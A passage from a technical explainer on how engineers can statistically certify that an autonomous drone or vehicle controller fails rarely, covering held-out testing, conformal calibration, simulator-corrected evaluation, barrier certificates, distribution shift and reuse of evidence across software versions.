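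The proof relies on every step of the procedure being unchanged if any of the unused conditions were removed. Those conditions are still not a true test set, because the procedure checked them before leaving them out. For the drone, with t = 0.001 and 95% confidence, a training set that ends with 10 conditions requires about 21,800 recorded conditions in total. An engineer who mistook the unused 21,790 for fresh tests would claim a bound of 0.00014, about a seventh of the valid 0.001. If the training set ends with 100 conditions, the total rises to about 134,000.

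Demanding higher confidence raises the requirement comparatively little. A developer who tries ten training methods and keeps the best has to divide α by ten, which raises the 21,800 to about 26,100.

On the linear system with 128 disturbance sequences, Pick-to-Learn bounded the failure probability at 29.4% on average, against 35.3% for PAC-Bayes, and its controllers failed slightly less often. In another experiment, a simulated drone had to reach a target in gusty air without entering unsafe areas. Pick-to-Learn certified a success rate above 64% on average from 50 recorded gust sequences. An established method, which first builds a model guaranteed to contain the true dynamics, certified 38%. The lowest failure bound that Paccagnan and colleagues report in figures comes from a simpler task, predicting where an oscillator will end up. With 2,000 samples and 99% confidence, it averaged 3.4%.

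These comparisons favour Pick-to-Learn because the data sets are small and withholding any sample from training worsens the result. A developer with 21,800 recorded conditions could instead train on 18,800 and keep 3,000 for an ordinary test, probably with little loss in performance.

Pick-to-Learn and PAC-Bayes training are also harder to use on a real machine, because both require testing each new version of the controller in every recorded condition. Engineers can replay a gust as often as they like in a simulator but not outdoors, so they have to replay the recorded gusts in a model of the drone, and that model's errors then affect the certificate. A held-out test avoids this problem because the drone flies each landing only once, with the finished controller.

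### A margin set on held-out runs

Conformal methods hold some data back and use it to set a margin, rather than only to count failures. Suppose the operator must fence off the ground around the landing pad. After training, the drone makes 999 calibration landings, and the operator measures how far each touchdown is from the centre and puts the fence at the largest distance. If the next landing comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to hold any place in the ranking of all 1,000 distances, so the probability that it is the farthest and falls outside the fence is 1 in 1,000. This holds for any distribution of distances, as long as the landings are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

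That 0.001 is an average over all the sets of 999 calibration landings the operator might have recorded. Once the fence is up, its exceedance rate is fixed and depends on how extreme the recorded landings were. The rate is above ε exactly when none of those landings fell in the most extreme share ε of the distribution, which happens with probability (1 − ε)⁹⁹⁹. For ε = 0.001, that is 37%, so more than a third of operators who follow this procedure will have a fence that landings cross more often than the stated rate.

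| Calibration landings, fence at the largest distance | Average exceedance rate | Chance that this fence's rate is above 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | 0.001 | 37% |
| 1,999 | 0.0005 | 14% |
| 2,995 | 0.00033 | 5% |
| 4,603 | 0.00022 | 1% |

Reducing the chance to 5% takes 2,995 landings, the same number as in the binomial test without failures, because the equation is the same. Collecting more data doesn't reduce the chance if the average stays at 0.001. With 9,999 landings and the fence at the tenth-largest distance, which keeps that average, the chance that the fence's rate exceeds 0.001 rises to 46%. But the excess is smaller, with one fence in twenty having a rate above about 0.0016, compared with 0.003 for 999 landings.

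Whether the average is good enough depends on who is deciding. An insurer covering thousands of separately calibrated drones pays for the total number of accidents, which the average determines. An authority deciding whether one drone type meets t needs the guarantee in the last column. Paccagnan and colleagues give the general formula for that guarantee, so conformal calibration can provide either one, but a reader of a certificate has to check which one it contains.

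Conformal risk control extends the average guarantee from a margin to other adjustable settings and other losses. One such setting is the drift limit at which the drone's monitor aborts a descent. With λ measuring how strict the limit is, and a loss Lᵢ(λ) of 1 if landing i fails and 0 otherwise, the engineers choose the least strict λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ t

The added 1 counts the next landing as a failure. The average failure rate is then at most t, provided a stricter limit never turns a safe landing into a failed one. Even with no failures, meeting t = 0.001 takes 999 landings.

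### Replacing a controller that already works

Operators often have an old controller with a good record and a better one that has never been deployed. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the old controller to decide how far to move towards the new one. Both controllers must choose their actions at random, with known probabilities. The method caps the probability of each action under the new controller at β times its probability under the old one, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The result is close to the old controller when β is small and close to the new one when β is large. Reweighting the old data, as in importance sampling, gives an estimate of the failure rate for each β. The method raises β in steps and stops before this estimate, including an allowance for a failure on the next run, exceeds t.

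Standard conformal risk control does not cover this case, because the failure rate may go up and down as β rises. Prinster and colleagues drop that requirement and prove that, for a loss between 0 and 1,

average failure rate ≤ t + max(t, 1 − t) × s

where s is the average relative change in β when one run in the record is replaced by another. At their risk levels, s can be moderately small without spoiling the result. At the drone's threshold it would have to be tiny. If replacing one landing changed β by 1% on average, the bound would be 0.011, eleven times t.

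The theorem holds for finite samples, but only on average over calibration sets. It also assumes that the old controller's risk is already acceptable and that the mix of operating conditions is stable. The probabilities are harder to handle for a landing because it consists of many actions in a row. If the new controller makes each of 500 commands 1% more probable, the whole sequence becomes about 145 times more probable, and a few of the old controller's landings dominate the estimate.

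None of the main experiments involves a physical machine. In one, the method chose which examples to learn from in three data sets, including one on robot-arm motion, and kept constraint violations at the target of 20%. In another, it designed sequences for test problems that imitate those in molecular engineering. Without the control, more than 80% of proposals became infeasible, and the best designs came from permitting an infeasibility rate somewhat above 60%.

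Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, address the weakness of an average guarantee. Their controller keeps learning while in use, so each version influences the data that train and test the next. At every update, they want the chosen version to have p > t with probability at most α. They estimate the failure rate of each version in a finite set of candidates, add a margin that covers the largest likely underestimate among them, and deploy only a version whose total is below t. If no version qualifies, they use a known safe controller.

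The proof would hold for finite samples if the engineers knew the exact size of that margin. They have to approximate it with normally distributed random numbers, so the guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited data. The guarantee also requires every action to keep a minimum probability. When failures are rare, the error rate on a real sample can exceed α. For a single drone controller that never changes, with α = 5%, the formula approves after 2,644 landings without a failure. A drone with p = 0.001 would pass that test 7% of the time.

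The limit of α also applies to each update separately. With α at 10%, as in two of Guo and colleagues' experiments, ten updates with independent errors would have up to a 65% chance of including at least one unsafe version. Guo and colleagues report that the method met its targets in practice, including a false-negative rate below 4% in a breast-cancer diagnosis task repeated 500 times. That is encouraging for risks of a few per cent, where failures are common enough for the normal approximation to work.

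### A limit on wrong deployment decisions

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, calibrate the deployment decision itself. Their data points are whole controllers. They trained about 500 for calibration, using 18 configurations and 28 random seeds, and labelled each one unsafe if it failed in more than 5% of simulated operating scenarios. A separate neural network predicts a new controller's risk from a search for the boundary between safe and failed runs. A conformal correction, calculated from the 500 labelled controllers, then raises that prediction. The system deploys the controller if the corrected risk is at most 5%, rejects it if even the uncorrected risk is higher, and otherwise abstains and leaves a conventional controller in charge. The theorem is

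P(the system deploys the controller, and the controller is unsafe) ≤ 0.10

This is closer to the question of deployment than a bound on p, but it only limits how often a controller is both unsafe and deployed, over many controllers from the same source. If the system deployed only 20% of controllers, half of those could be unsafe without exceeding the limit. If fewer than 10% of all trained controllers were unsafe, deploying all of them would also satisfy it.

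In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, the system reached a definite decision in 88.6% of cases, and 4.4% of the deployed controllers were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The unsafe share of deployed controllers is the more useful quantity, but the theorem does not bound it. That share rose to 19.4% when operating conditions differed by 30% from those assumed and nobody recalibrated the system.

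The new controller also has to be exchangeable with the calibration controllers. A developer who trains fifty controllers and submits the best breaks that assumption, as Jang and colleagues note. Lowering the threshold to the drone's 0.001 would also require much more accurate labels. Jang and colleagues consider 500 scenarios per controller enough for their purposes, but a controller with p = 0.002 would show no failures in 37% of such tests and be labeled "safe".

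### How low can these bounds go?

The lowest failure rates that these experiments certified or set as a target are 3.4% for Pick-to-Learn, 4% for Guo and colleagues, and 5% for DEPLOY-RL. The drone's threshold is 0.1%, and requirements for critical aircraft equipment are many orders of magnitude stricter. Better mathematics could close part of this gap, since several of the bounds are about twice the true rate, but the rest depends on how much data exists.

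The minimum of 2,995 landings from the ordinary test applies here too, because a smaller data set has more than a 5% chance of missing a danger that occurs once in a thousand landings. A method that assumes nothing about the distribution cannot get below that minimum, however it divides the data between training and testing. A developer with fewer landings will fall short of the threshold even if every landing is used for both purposes, and a developer with many more can set 2,995 aside for testing.

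## Does a bound computed in a simulator or model hold for the real machine?

Engineers who have too few real drone landings can simulate millions more, but the resulting bound applies to the simulated drone. It also applies to the real drone only if the engineers can bound how often the real one fails where the simulated one succeeds.

Imagine flying every landing twice in the same conditions, once in reality and once in the simulator. Sometimes only the real landing fails, which is a missed failure, and sometimes only the simulated one fails, which is a false alarm. If p_sim is the failure probability in the simulator, then

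p = p_sim + P(missed failure) − P(false alarm)

The last two terms together make up the simulator gap. False alarms can only make the simulator too pessimistic, so a cautious assessor can leave them out:

p ≤ p_sim + P(missed failure)

If the assessor bounds each term on the right at 97.5% confidence, the sum bounds p at 95%.

The gap can be zero even when the simulator is wrong about every failure. Suppose the real drone fails one landing in a thousand, always in a crosswind from the left, and the simulated drone fails equally often but always in a crosswind from the right. The gap is zero, but the probability of a missed failure is 0.001. At a site where the wind mostly blows from the left, the simulator would greatly underestimate the failure probability.

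Some missed failures come from how a simulator scores a trial rather than from its physics. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Binary Success* that success rates for grasping an object are often above 95% on standard robot-arm benchmarks. When they counted a simulated grasp as a success only if the robot held the correct part of the object, the best policy succeeded 80% of the time.

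### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. Their method, SureSim, estimates the average score of a robot arm's policy over many objects and starting positions. The evaluators draw n + N situations from the operating distribution, recreate all of them in the simulator, and choose n of them at random for real trials as well. The estimate is

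average simulated score in all n + N situations + average of (real score − simulated score) in the n paired situations

The second average is the correction term. It removes the simulator's bias on average, however large that bias is, because the paired trials measure it. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference and developed it for problems such as classifying galaxies, where people label a few images and a computer model labels the rest.

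The evaluators have to choose the paired situations at random. For the drone whose simulator makes gusts too weak, the simulated failure probability is 0.00039 and the real one is 0.00069. If the engineers fly the paired landings only on calm days, when the simulator is accurate, the correction settles at zero and the estimate stays at 0.00039. If they choose the landings at random, 5% will be in gusts and the correction will settle at 0.0003, bringing the estimate to the real value of 0.00069.

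SureSim's confidence interval is valid for any number of trials, as long as scores lie between 0 and 1. For each possible value of the true average, the method places a series of imaginary bets that pay off if the value is wrong, and discards the value if the winnings reach 1/α times the stake. Ville's inequality, which also underlies the drone's sequential test, limits the probability of discarding the true average to at most α. The interval is narrower than one from real trials alone only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do.

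Badithela and colleagues tested policies on a real robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, each of which also had a 3D model in the simulator. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on other objects. To bring the simulator closer to reality, they used the same random seed in both and averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions around each real starting point. The correlation between real and simulated scores was about 0.7. With 60 paired evaluations, adding 700 simulated ones narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, which reduced the number of hardware trials needed by over 25%. For a more general policy, π₀, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%.

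The method did not help when Badithela and colleagues left out π₀'s hardest starting position. The average real score was then 0.983, and the correlation between real and simulated scores fell to −0.05. Their difference had a variance of 0.029, twice the variance of the real scores, so no amount of simulation narrowed the interval. The robot rarely failed, and the simulator could not predict when it would. A controller that is nearly ready for deployment is much closer to this case than to the tomato policy, whose average real score was 0.246.

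The experiments also violate the theorem's assumption that all situations come from one distribution. No large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so the additional simulated objects came from a separate repository. In the experiment with the 20% saving, π₀ averaged 0.820 in simulation on the paired objects and 0.772 on the additional ones. This gap lowers the estimate to about 0.78, although the real trials averaged 0.825. The gap may be due to chance, but if the repository's objects are harder to handle, the interval is not valid for the real ones.

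### The same idea with driving data

The method of control variates also combines real and simulated results, but gives the simulator an adjustable weight β. If F is the real result and G the simulated one, the estimate is the average of F − βG over n paired trials, plus β times the average of G over k additional simulations. With the best choice of β, its variance is

(Var(F) / n) × (1 − ρ² × k / (k + n))

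where ρ is the correlation between F and G. A simulator that predicts nothing receives a weight of zero and does no harm. One with a correlation of 0.9 can remove up to 81% of the variance.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, applied this to real drives reconstructed in a simulator. For 138 paired events at intersections, they measured how close the car came to another vehicle. The real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995, and 781 additional simulated events reduced the variance by 83%. Real driving alone would have needed 807 events for the same precision. For a four-legged robot, the correlation between real and simulated errors in following speed commands was only 0.07, and 400 additional simulations left the variance almost unchanged. Training a network to predict the real error raised the correlation to 0.62, but the training used up 50 of the 200 real trials,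 and the variance fell by only 6%.

Developers often have plenty of related data but no pairs. The data may come from earlier policies, simulations or another country. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network on such data to predict a result from a description of the scene. It averages the network's predictions over many scenes from the intended environment, then corrects that average with evaluations that were not used in training. A poor network makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. In the best case, using results from five earlier driving policies to evaluate a sixth reduced the variance by 38.4%, although a detailed simulation stood in for real driving. Using American results to evaluate a policy in Germany reduced the variance by 15% to 20%.

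These methods estimate averages, and the average closest distance is not enough to work out how often the distance reaches zero. Both papers leave measures of rare, severe outcomes to future work. Their intervals are also less reliable than SureSim's, because they depend on a variance estimated from a limited number of trials. Badithela and colleagues point out that this estimate can be lower than the true variance. In their test of the *Sim2Val* method, the intervals seemed to miss the true average more often as the number of simulations grew.

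### Why pairing saves little when failures are rare

For a landing that either succeeds or fails, the real outcomes have a variance of about p. The difference between real and simulated outcomes has a variance roughly equal to the probability that they disagree. When p is 0.001, the SureSim correction therefore helps only if the simulator gives the wrong outcome in fewer than one landing in a thousand.

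The engineers could instead bound the probability of a missed failure directly. If they fly 300 paired landings and the simulator is right every time, the upper bound is about 0.01, ten times the drone's threshold of 0.001. To reduce the bound to 0.001, they need 2,995 paired landings, as many as for an ordinary test of the drone. Even then, the bound equals the whole threshold, so it allows for no failures in the simulator.

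Pairing can still help a good drone pass. Suppose p is 0.0005 and the simulator reproduces nine in ten real failures without false alarms. Unlimited simulation then gives p_sim = 0.00045, so the engineers have to show that missed failures have a probability below 0.00055. This takes about 5,450 paired landings without a missed failure. The drone has a 76% chance of passing, because failures that the simulator predicts do not count against it. The ordinary test needs about 19,400 landings for an 82% chance. But this example assumes a correlation of 0.95 between individual simulated and real failures, far higher than any in the robot-arm experiments.

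Even with a perfect simulator, the engineers need at least 2,995 real landings unless they have other evidence that the simulator is accurate. Only real landings can reveal a danger that is missing from the simulator, such as ice on the propellers.

Engineers can also gather evidence by testing parts of the drone separately. They can take tens of thousands of altimeter readings on a test bench in a day and measure the drone's response to gusts in a wind tunnel. Suppose these tests justify the claim that the real touchdown point is always within 20 centimetres of the simulated one. The engineers can then shrink the simulated landing area by 20 centimetres on every side, so that any real landing outside the true area also counts as a failure in the simulation. This approach requires far fewer real landings, but it depends on the engineers identifying every important source of error.

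### Bounds proved from a mathematical model

If engineers can describe the drone's motion with equations, they can sometimes prove a bound on its failure probability without running any landings. One tool for this is a stochastic barrier certificate, a function B that gives every state x of the drone a risk score. The score must never be negative and must be at least 1 in every unsafe state. From any state, the expected score after the next step must be at most the current score plus a small constant c. Then, for a drone that starts in state x₀,

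P(the drone reaches an unsafe state within T steps) ≤ B(x₀) + cT

The proof extends Ville's inequality. A score that starts low and hardly rises on average can only rarely reach 1.

For example, let x be the drone's sideways drift in metres, and let any drift of 1 metre or more be unsafe. At each step, the controller halves the drift and the wind adds a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The function B(x) = x⁴ satisfies the conditions with c = 0.0000225, so a drone that starts without drift reaches 1 metre during a descent of 40 steps with probability at most 0.0009. The function x² also satisfies the conditions, but with c = 0.0025, which gives a looser bound of 0.1. Any function that satisfies the conditions gives a valid bound, but the hard part is finding one that gives a tight bound.

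A wrong model can make the bound false, and checking the original proof would not reveal the mistake. If the real wind adds 10 centimetres per step instead of 5, the bound from x⁴ rises sixteenfold to 0.014.

An interval Markov decision process can account for some of this uncertainty. Analysts divide the possible states into small cells and give each move from one cell to another a range of probabilities instead of a single value. A program called a model checker then finds the lowest probability of safe behaviour that these ranges allow. The result holds for the real machine if the true probabilities lie inside the ranges. However, the number of cells grows quickly with the number of variables. A drone described by six variables, each divided into 50 parts, has more than 15 billion cells.

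### Why camera input is hard to model

Both kinds of proof require a prediction of what the controller does in each state. This is difficult if the drone lands by camera, because the image depends on sunlight, shadows, wet surfaces and dirt on the lens as well as on the drone's position. Nobody has an equation for the probability of every possible image, so analysts usually leave out the image and model the error in the position that a neural network estimates from it.

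One way to do this is a perception contract, which Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* described in January 2024. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois first proves that a vehicle is safe as long as its perception error stays within a stated limit, then provides a statistical guarantee that the network's error stays within it. The article compares this to driving with a speedometer known to be wrong by at most 5 miles per hour. The driver can avoid speeding by keeping the reading at least 5 below the speed limit.

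Establishing a bound of 0.001 on violations per landing requires as many landings for the statistical part of the contract as for an ordinary test of the drone. The engineers cannot count a thousand images from one landing as a thousand independent trials, since the same glare may affect them all. Dragos Margineantu of Boeing, who worked with Mitra, told Quanta Magazine that most errors happen when engineers wrongly think they know something.

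Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, join a proof of this kind to a test of whether its perception model fits a new environment. Their method has three steps:

1. In each cell, they record how often the network makes each possible error and use the Clopper–Pearson method to turn the counts into ranges. Together with the known controller and equations of motion, these ranges define an interval Markov decision process.
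2. A model checker calculates the lowest probability of safe behaviour that the ranges allow.
3. They collect new data in the environment where the system will operate. From a uniform prior, they calculate the probability that the error rates there lie inside the original ranges.

The result is a statement such as "with 70% confidence that the model fits this environment, the system is safe with probability at least 0.9". Wider ranges raise the confidence but lower the guaranteed probability of safety.

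In one case study, a simulated agent had to reach a target that it could locate only approximately. Using 200 estimates in each of 576 cells, the method proved, with a stated confidence of 95%, that the agent succeeds with probability at least 0.69 from the farthest starting point and 0.84 from the nearest. The agent succeeded every time in four sets of 1,000 test runs, so the bound was very loose. Wide cells can cause much of this looseness. In a separate comparison, reducing the cell width from 1 to 0.5 raised the guaranteed probability from 0.036 to 0.9998 for the same agent.

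The validation step gave 65% to 78% confidence that the model fitted the original environment. It gave 0% in ten environments where a constant error in the agent's estimates had reduced its success rate to between 2.5% and 50.5%. The separation is clear, but the changes tested were severe. Peper and colleagues excluded smaller ones because they could not tell whether the model still applied.

The other case study used a simulated car that has to build up speed between two hills to get out of a valley. A neural network estimated the car's position from noisy images. From some states, the car's probability of reaching the top within 200 steps was at least 0.9991. However, in the two states that Peper and colleagues report, the car was only a few steps from the top, at or near full speed.

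Even in these small problems, the confidence figures require careful interpretation. The theorem requires a figure for the whole model, but the reported validation confidence is the median over all cells, so the model may fit worse in up to half of them. Peper and colleagues chose the median so that cells with little data wouldn't dominate the result, but a drone may fail in exactly the states it seldom visits. The published procedure also appears to apply the 95% to each cell separately, not to all 576 at once. If an error never occurs in 200 estimates from a cell, its probability there could still be 1.5%. If one such error could cause a crash, the engineers would need many more images to support a bound of 0.001.

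### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using proofs of this kind for advanced AI systems generally. Its framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. For the drone, the world model would include the wind, the motors and the sensors, the specification would define a safe landing, and the verifier might use a barrier certificate.

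Every such guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model, and critics doubt that anyone can validate a model of an open environment. Only a fairly small number of physical influences affect a landing drone, but a household robot also meets children, pets and other people's machines, and a proof about its behaviour doesn't cover anything the modellers left out. Testing the model's predictions has the same difficulty as testing the drone, because it takes many trials to confirm that a failure is rare.

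Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model does not have to be complete or exact. It can represent an unknown quantity as a range, without assigning probabilities to the values, and the proof then covers every value in the range. People can also inspect an explicit model and dispute its assumptions, which they can't easily do with a neural network. Supporters of the approach add that a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens during operation and switch to a safe backup when they differ.

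This reply works well for known quantities with uncertain values, such as the strength of a gust. It works less well for influences the model omits, since a wide range for wind speed does not cover a kite string across the approach path. Very wide ranges also make the proof less useful, because their worst case may rule out a controller that is safe in practice. A monitor can help if it detects the effect of an omission in time and the system still has a safe action available. For example, a drone that detects unexpected drift at 20 metres can climb away unless its battery is nearly empty.

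## What if operation differs from the tests?

Even with a perfect simulator or a large fleet of real drones, engineers measure the failure probability only for the kinds of landing they test. The formula behind the 2,995 landings assumes that test landings are independent, so the outcome of one does not change the chances of the next. It also assumes that they are identically distributed, meaning that each is a random draw from the operating distribution with the same controller, and that landings in service follow that same distribution.

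A real test programme can break these conditions in several ways:

- Landings on the same day share the same weather, so failures tend to come together.
- The operator moves to another town, or winter arrives, and the mix of conditions changes.
- The developer updates the software, so the earlier landings belong to a different controller.
- People adapt. Pedestrians who learn that self-driving cars always stop may step out in front of them more often, and people who get used to the drone may stand closer to its landing pad.

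Adaptation is especially awkward because deployment itself causes it, so no test before deployment can sample it.

### Failures that come in clusters

Ten drones that each land 50 times a day complete the 2,995 landings in six days. Suppose the drone fails only when the wind comes over a nearby building, which happens on one day in a hundred, and that on such a day it fails one landing in ten. Its failure probability is then 0.001, so it should pass the test only about 5% of the time. But there is a 94% chance that none of the six test days has that wind, in which case the drone passes. Fifty landings on a day with that wind would almost certainly include a failure, so at 50 landings a day the engineers would have to test for about 300 days to bring the drone's chance of passing down to 5%.

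Engineers who know nothing about how failures cluster within a day can count each day as one trial. If every day has the same number of landings, the share of days with a failure is at least as high as the share of landings that fail, so an upper bound on the share of days also holds for the share of landings. But they would then need 2,995 days without a failure, more than eight years.

Salako and Zhao collect several reasons why software failures cluster. The inputs that make a system fail often lie close together, so a system that receives one is likely to receive others soon afterwards. A failure may also corrupt the software's internal state, or the surroundings may become steadily more difficult, as when an aircraft flies into a storm. Besides the failure probability, their model uses Λ, the probability that a trial fails if the previous one did. When trials are independent, Λ equals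 the failure probability. If the drone fails one landing in a thousand and Λ is 0.5, failures come in runs of two on average, and the drone passes the 2,995-landing test 22% of the time. If Λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and it passes 74% of the time.

Salako and Zhao find cases where assuming independence supports a conservative claim, so the assumption does not always make an assessment too optimistic. They also find cases where a record with no failures gives less confidence than a record with a few. A likely explanation is that isolated failures are evidence against clustering.

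### How much can a change of conditions add?

Suppose the engineers have measured the drone's failure probability perfectly at its inland site, where it is 0.00069, and the operator now wants to use the drone in the coastal town. How much higher the failure probability could be there depends on what the engineers know about how the two places differ.

One measure of that difference is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. If the distance is D, the failure probability can rise by at most D, because "the landing fails" is one such event. A distance of 0.01 can add as much as 0.01, or ten times the drone's threshold, to p. The limit is this loose because it covers the case where the drone fails in exactly the situations that become more common.

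A limit on how much more common any situation becomes is often more useful. If no situation becomes more than M times as frequent, p can rise at most M-fold. With M = 2, the engineers can show that p stays below 0.001 in operation by showing that it is below 0.0005 in the original conditions, which takes 5,990 landings without a failure instead of 2,995.

Gusts affect 5% of landings inland and 15% on the coast, so the distance between the two weather mixes is 0.10 and M is 3.

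| What the engineers know about the coast | Highest p they must allow for |
|---|---|
| The total variation distance is 0.10 | 0.101 |
| No condition is more than 3 times as frequent | 0.0021 |
| The shares of calm and gusty landings, and the failure probability in each | 0.00167 |

Engineers can prepare for different weather mixes by testing each condition separately. If the drone completes about 4,450 landings in calm air and 1,870 in gusts, all without a failure, it meets the threshold at 95% confidence in any town where gusts affect no more than 15% of landings. This requires about twice as many landings as the ordinary test. The result holds on the coast only if gusts there are no more dangerous than inland gusts. If they are stronger, or carry salt spray that blurs the camera, the failure probability measured inland does not apply.

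None of this helps with conditions that were absent from the tests, because the ratio of their frequency in operation to their frequency in the tests is infinite. The engineers must add the whole share of landings in untested conditions to their bound, since all of those landings might fail. If 0.1% of landings occur in such conditions and all of them fail, those failures alone reach the threshold. For a drone that flies around the clock, 0.1% of a year is less than nine hours, so one night of freezing fog could be enough.

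### Why the original tests cannot show the size of the shift

The drone's inland test record would be the same whether the coastal town had gusts in 15% of landings or in 50%, so any limit on D or M has to come from other evidence. That evidence need not include failures, or even landings. Wind records from the coast are enough to estimate how often gusts occur there, although not how the drone behaves in them.

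*Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for measuring how well a set of driving tests matches conditions on the road. The method divides conditions into categories. In the paper's simplified example, there are two kinds each of weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed, which gives 32 combinations. The testers know exactly how often each combination occurs in their tests, but can only estimate how often it occurs on the road from a limited sample. The method therefore starts from a range of priors, updates them on that sample, and gives the total variation distance between the two distributions as an interval. A wide interval means that the testers need more data from the road.

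This is better than assuming that the tests are representative, but it is too coarse for a threshold of 0.001. If the 32 combinations were equally common and the testers had 1,000 observations from operation, they would measure a distance of about 0.07 even if nothing had shifted. Estimating the share of gusty landings to within 0.0005 would take about 730,000 independent observations, or 83 years of hourly wind readings. The categories also miss any change within them, such as gusts becoming stronger but no more or less frequent.

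Large shifts are much easier to detect. Suppose the operator counts gusty landings on the coast and, after each landing, calculates how many times more likely the record is if 15% of landings are gusty than if the expected 5% are. If the share has risen to 15%, this ratio reaches 20 after about 45 landings on average. An operator who counted only failures would need about 6,000 landings, including ten failures, for equally strong evidence that p had risen from 0.00069 to 0.00167. Both figures assume independent landings, so gusts that last all day would delay the warning from the gust count. Even so, operators who measure the condition that changed can detect the change long before they could from failures alone.

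### Carrying a record to a new version or city

Software updates create a more frequent problem. Salako and Muhammad state that their results on logs of an autonomous vehicle's safety monitor apply only until the next significant software update or change of environment. A developer with one drone that lands 50 times a day collects 1,500 landings a month. If the developer makes a significant update to the controller every month, and the count restarts each time, no version completes the 2,995 landings.

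Zhao and colleagues offer a way to reuse part of the old record. Their method treats a new version and a new city in the same way. System A has completed n_A trials without a failure, and the assessor wants to know how many trials, n_B, system B must complete. The assessor needs two prior beliefs: confidence θ that A meets its design goal ε, and confidence φ that B is no worse than A. As in other forms of conservative Bayesian inference, the method then finds the worst prior that fits these beliefs. When φ is greater than 1 − θ, this prior contains three cases:

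- With probability φ + θ − 1, both systems only just meet the goal ε.
- With probability 1 − θ, both systems are just above the threshold t.
- With probability 1 − φ, A is almost perfect and B is just above the threshold.

If φ is no greater than 1 − θ, the guaranteed confidence in B is zero. Otherwise, Bayes' rule gives

P(B's failure probability ≤ t) ≥ G / (G + H + J)

where

G = (φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)ⁿ, with n = n_A + n_B

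H = (1 − θ)(1 − t)ⁿ, with the same n

J = (1 − φ) × (1 − p_l)^(n_A) × (1 − t)^(n_B)

and p_l is the lowest failure probability the assessor considers possible. A's clean record makes H small, because a dangerous A would probably have failed. It hardly reduces J, because J describes the case in which A really is excellent and B is not. Only trials with B can rule that case out.

Zhao and colleagues return to the self-driving example, in which an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 69 million fatality-free miles to accept that A is at least as safe as human drivers. The table shows how much further B must drive to support the same claim. The last column applies the formula to the drone, with θ = 90%, ε = 0.0001, p_l = 0.000001 and 830 clean landings by version A.

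| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles without a fatality | Further clean landings |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | none |
| 99% | about 19 million | about 240 |
| 80% | about 170 million | about 2,190 |

If the assessor is 80% confident that B is no worse than A (φ = 80%), B needs more than twice as much testing as A did, even though A's record counts in B's favour. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor was 90% confident that A met its goal, but in the worst case the two beliefs together give B only a 70% chance of meeting the goal. An assessor who could defend 90% confidence in B directly would do better to ignore A and require 830 landings from B. Even reducing φ from 100% to 99% adds 240 landings to the drone's required testing.

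A longer record for A can eventually reduce confidence in B, an effect that Zhao and colleagues call "too good to be true". Suppose φ is 99% and nobody has yet tested version B of the drone. After 3,000 clean landings by A, the assessor has 98% confidence that B meets the threshold. After 30,000, that confidence falls to 82%, and B needs about 1,580 landings of its own. This happens because so many clean landings suggest that A is far better than its goal, and in the worst prior A is that good only when B is too dangerous. The effect does not justify withholding A's record. An assessor who finds the result unreasonable has to justify a further belief that rules it out, such as a higher minimum for A's failure probability.

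*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) has since extended this reasoning to vehicles whose developers claim to have improved them. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an unchanged vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving, with the same threshold and goal as the drone. Difficult conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, and the paper uses this difference to support 90% confidence that summer is no worse. It also assumes 80% confidence that the vehicle meets its goal in each season.

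With 200 clean summer scenarios, they report that 1,000 clean winter scenarios raise confidence from 0.844 to about 0.899, where it levels off. They conclude that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. The confidence figures seem too high for their stated beliefs. With no winter record, the formula for a single system gives 0.827. With 1,000 winter scenarios, a prior that fits every stated belief gives 0.847, and a much longer winter record would lower the figure again. Their practical conclusion holds, because the 1,000 winter scenarios are still worth only about 160 summer ones. They leave software updates to future work.

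### Can an update make a better controller more dangerous?

Whichever formula the assessor uses, the result depends on the confidence that B is no worse than A. Weather statistics provide some support for this when the change is one of season. When the change is a software update, showing that the new controller makes fewer mistakes is not enough if the system also relies on a safety monitor, because the remaining mistakes may be those that the monitor cannot correct.

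Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, showed this in a driving simulator. They saved a learned controller at five stages of its training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios. A separate monitor used laser measurements to detect obstacles and apply the brakes. The monitor's coverage is the share of crashes it prevents. To measure it, they recorded each trip without the monitor, then replayed it with emergency braking enabled only in the last two seconds before the crash, so the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them.

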